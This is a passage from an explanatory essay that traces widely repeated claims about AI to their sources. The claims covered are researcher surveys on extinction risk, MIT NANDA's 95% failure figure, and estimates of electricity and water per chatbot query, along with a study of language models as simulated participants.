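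Single cases can still disprove sweeping claims, as one attack disproved the prediction that AI agents under test would never attack a real company. The biology trial is also good evidence about how much mid-2025 models helped novices, whatever the reason for choosing it as an example. That reason matters only when someone uses the trial to judge how well plausibility tracks truth.

To measure how well the public's sense of plausibility works for AI, researchers would need to list claims in advance, have people rate them, and score every claim, including the dull ones. If the claims were independent and half were true, researchers would need about 190 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing at the 5% significance level. Claims about AI are seldom independent, because one year of unexpectedly fast progress can make many forecasts too low at once. The list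 would therefore have to be longer, or cover several years and many kinds of claim.

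## Widely repeated claims about AI, traced to their sources

No published experiment appears to have tested whether repetition makes people more likely to believe claims about AI risk. Ye and colleagues describe materials ranging from trivia and general knowledge to headlines, rumours, opinions and marketing claims. The closest subject is probably climate science, where *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that repetition made skeptical claims more believable even to people who accepted the science.

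*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of an audience at Harvard University before and after an event on AI risk. Such a poll can't separate the effect of hearing a claim again from the effect of the speakers' arguments. The audience was also unusual. Before the event, its members put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

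Researchers could repeat the climate experiment with claims about AI. To measure accuracy as well as belief, they would need claims already known to be true or false, such as what an AI system did in a test or what a survey found, rather than forecasts of catastrophe.

### Simulated participants

Some social scientists use language models to simulate social media users, which is cheaper than recruiting participants. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák tested whether four models respond to repetition as people do. Each model acted as a user scrolling through five short news feeds. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and each of the others appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment.

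The last three ratings were a check on whether the effect of repetition was specific to truth. If repetition raised every rating about equally, the model would be rating familiar statements higher in general.

| Change in rating after repetition | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
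| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma showed a clear illusory truth effect. Qwen's rating of importance rose more than its rating of truth, and GPT-5-nano's rating of truth did not change significantly. An earlier experiment, *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), found a truth-specific effect in a version of GPT-3. Researchers who use a model to predict how people respond to repeated claims could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the model.

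Even Gemma may resemble people only superficially. The earlier feeds were still in the model's input when it rated the statements, whereas a person has to rely on memory. Its ratings also rose by about one point, roughly twice the rise that Hasher and colleagues found in students on a seven-point scale. The other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements themselves did (25% and 24%). On claims about AI risk, a model's answers may also reflect how its developer trained it to talk about AI.

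### Half of AI researchers and a 10% chance of extinction

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI comes from surveys by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 respondents, who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts told them that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their "current best guesses".

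AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 48% of respondents gave this at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it no chance. AI Impacts later decided that "extremely bad" was ambiguous. It had also asked some respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and others about the same outcome if humans fail to control AI.

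| Survey | Outcome | Median estimate | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Half or less |
| 2022 | The same, through loss of control | 10% | Half or more |
| 2023 | Several versions | 5% or 10% | 38% to 51% |
| December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, three versions combined | 10% | 51% |

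In 2022, then, "half" was accurate for the question about loss of control and nearly accurate for the question about extremely bad outcomes. The medians are odd, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain the oddity. If 150 people answer a question and half say 10% or more, the true share among similar researchers could easily be from 42% to 58%.

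The claim that half of AI researchers expect a 10% chance of extinction soon circulated without the details that the question also covered disempowerment and that many researchers saw almost no risk. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin objects to the claim's use by Max Tegmark, Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari, three prominent writers and speakers on AI.

The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The repeated claim matched the top of that range. On the most general version of the question, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5%, so at least half of them gave 5% or less.

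Reporters made new mistakes with the new numbers. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5% median an average, although the average was 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines in January 2024 saying that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Such headlines suggest that researchers agreed on a figure, when their answers differed enormously.

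AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median answer to the general version had risen from 5% to 10%.

The doubling exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. The average rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers also remained divided. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the estimates were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%.

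### Whether the respondents represent AI researchers

The latest survey supports the "half of researchers" claim only if the people who answered resemble those who didn't. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of the recipients responded. The 51% represents about 760 people. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

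AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that worried researchers inflated the 2023 results. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients would not have known that the survey asked about extinction. About 95% of people who started the survey reached the end, which suggests that few left in protest at the questions. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey because of that subject.

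That last comparison is the most convincing of these arguments, though it doesn't rule out other kinds of bias. Women were about two-thirds as likely as others to respond and gave less extreme answers. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond but gave higher estimates of the risk, so having fewer of them probably lowered the result. AI Impacts ran these checks on the 2023 survey, in which 15% of those invited took part. The response rate was lower in 2024, which leaves more room for error.

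A researcher who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write 5% or 10% on a survey without intending a precise probability. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an online discussion, one participant observes that machine-learning researchers do not talk in public as if half of them thought their work had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Another doubts that the survey numbers reflect researchers' settled views.

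The wording of a question can change the answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked the similar question of when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098, 56 years later. The answers about extinction were more consistent across versions of the question, but AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but weak evidence of its size.

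### How many sources there are for 10%

The survey results come from one organisation, AI Impacts, which asked nearly the same questions of overlapping groups of researchers four times from 2016 to 2024. Each round is new evidence about what researchers think, but any fault in the wording could affect every round. Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed researchers in 2019 with a similar question about extremely bad outcomes and got a median of 2%, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The questions were not identical, so the lower figure doesn't show that the higher one is wrong.

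People who follow the news will also have met "10%" in other contexts.

| Who gave the estimate | What might happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date in the general question | Median of 10% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate | Human extinction | No date given | 10% to 20% |
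| Over 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years | 10% |
| 241 language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date given | Median of 10% |

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports the estimates by Hubinger and Hinton, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the MIT estimate. The MIT estimate applies only if no more safeguards are introduced, and it concerns a disaster far smaller than extinction. A reader who remembers only the number could count all these estimates as confirmations of one claim.

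News summaries can add to apparent agreement by attributing one person's forecast to a group. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate of over 10% within the next decade to Hubinger alone. The summary at the top attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which ends sooner.

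The estimate from language models comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which reports how models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than researchers gave. But language models are trained on overlapping collections of text, which probably include discussions of the AI Impacts surveys, so many of the 241 answers may partly copy the same earlier estimates. If a person asks a chatbot whether the 10% figure is right, the chatbot may only be repeating it.

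### The 95% failure rate of companies' AI projects

The claim that 95% of companies' generative-AI projects fail suits people who think the technology is overrated. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, which develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these was a random sample of companies or projects.

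The report concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Its breakdown of the results is more complicated.

| Share of organisations that | Custom or task-specific tools | General chatbots such as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Put them into successful use | 5% | 40% |

The 95% includes organisations that never tried a custom tool. If every success began as a pilot, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded (5% out of 20%), and 75% failed. For general chatbots, the same calculation gives a success rate of 80%. News coverage in August 2025 nevertheless reported the result as 95% of pilots failing. The report's summary contributed to this, because it also said that only 5% of AI pilots were producing large financial gains.

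The report also defined success strictly. A tool had to produce a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit, as judged by users or executives, and many companies had not tracked such effects. The report warned that its figures were only roughly accurate because they came from interviews. It found that employees at most of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, and any benefit from that would be hard to see in a company's financial results.

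Other surveys from 2025 reported very different results. Researchers at the Wharton School found that about three-quarters of American business leaders reported positive returns from generative AI. In a McKinsey survey, fewer than 40% of respondents said AI had affected their company's overall operating profit. Both results can be true, since a project can pay for itself without visibly changing a large company's profit. Leaders may also exaggerate the success of projects they approved. None of the three surveys measured the share of projects that fail, but the McKinsey result alone makes it unlikely that 95% of companies got nothing from AI.

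All the articles that gave the 95% figure relied on one report, MIT NANDA's. The weaker claim that most companies had seen little financial effect from AI by 2025 has better evidence, because McKinsey's survey also supports it.

### The electricity and water behind a chatbot query

A common environmental criticism is that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search. Its main source is *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023), in which Alex de Vries used an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers. At 6.5 kilowatts each, they would use 564 megawatt-hours a day. The calculation then divides this by the number of daily requests:

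564,000,000 watt-hours / 195,000,000 requests = 2.9 watt-hours per request.

The figure for a search, 0.3 watt-hours, came from Google in 2009, so the comparison set an estimate for a new chatbot against a search engine from 14 years earlier. De Vries was mainly concerned with how much electricity AI might use in total if it spread to services such as search. The International Energy Agency and others gave the two figures more authority by repeating them in 2024, but they made no new measurements.

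The claim that each query uses a bottle of water greatly exaggerates the estimate it comes from. *Making AI Less Thirsty* (Li et al., 2023) estimated that GPT-3 used half a litre of water for 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres per response, depending on where and when it ran. This includes the water power stations use to generate the electricity.

Later estimates are much lower. In February 2025, Epoch AI calculated that a typical query to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, used about 0.3 watt-hours. That June, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he published no method. In August, Google published measurements from its own servers that covered idle machines and cooling as well as the chips that run the model.

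| Estimate | Electricity per response | Water per response |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries (2023), ChatGPT | 2.9 watt-hours | – |
| Li and colleagues (2023), GPT-3, US average | 4 watt-hours | 17 millilitres |
| Epoch AI (2025), GPT-4o | 0.3 watt-hours | – |
| Altman (2025), ChatGPT | 0.34 watt-hours | 0.32 millilitres |
| Google (2025), median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.26 millilitres |

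The electricity estimates fell about tenfold, partly because models and chips became more efficient and partly because the early assumptions were too high for typical queries. The water figures are harder to compare because Google left out the water that power stations use. If Gemini needed as much water per unit of electricity as Li and colleagues assumed, 0.24 watt-hours would require about one millilitre in total. That is four times Google's figure but a small fraction of the earlier estimate.

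A typical text query in 2025 therefore probably used about as much electricity as the old figure for a search, and far less than a bottle of water. These estimates don't cover all uses of AI. Epoch AI calculated that a query with a very long document attached could use about 40 watt-hours, and Google's median excludes images and video. Total use can also be large, even if each query uses little, when people and software send billions of queries.

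The widely repeated electricity claim comes from one calculation, and the water claim comes from one group's estimate. Three organisations published lower electricity figures, but two of them sell AI and benefit from appearing efficient. Epoch AI's calculation is a more useful check because it does not depend on either company's disclosure.

### A sample of repeated claims

In all three cases, the repeated version was less accurate than its source. Later evidence was closer to the claim about AI researchers and further from the claim about electricity. But these claims are included because they are famous and disputed. People rarely fact-check claims that are repeated correctly and cause no argument, so these cases cannot show how often repeated claims about AI are true.

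To estimate that share, researchers would have to sample from everything people hear about AI. They could take a random selection of articles, broadcasts and social media posts from one year, list every factual claim about AI in them, and group different wordings of the same claim. They would then count how often each claim was endorsed and how often it was denied, since an article that debunks a claim also repeats it.

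Next, researchers would randomly sample claims that appeared often and claims that appeared only once. They would need the second group as a comparison to tell whether repetition is a sign of truth. Fact-checkers would judge each claim exactly as worded, without knowing which group it came from. They would put forecasts that nobody can check yet in a separate category and record how many independent sources each claim had.

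If 60% of repeated claims and 50% of the others were true, researchers would need about 390 checkable claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if many claims came from the same few reports. Weighting each claim by the size of its audience would make the result better reflect the claims an ordinary person hears.

An experiment could then use the same claims. Participants would rate how much they believed a random selection of them before and after repetition, and say which ones they had already heard elsewhere. This would show how far repetition changes belief in claims about AI, and researchers could compare that change with how much more often the repeated claims were true.
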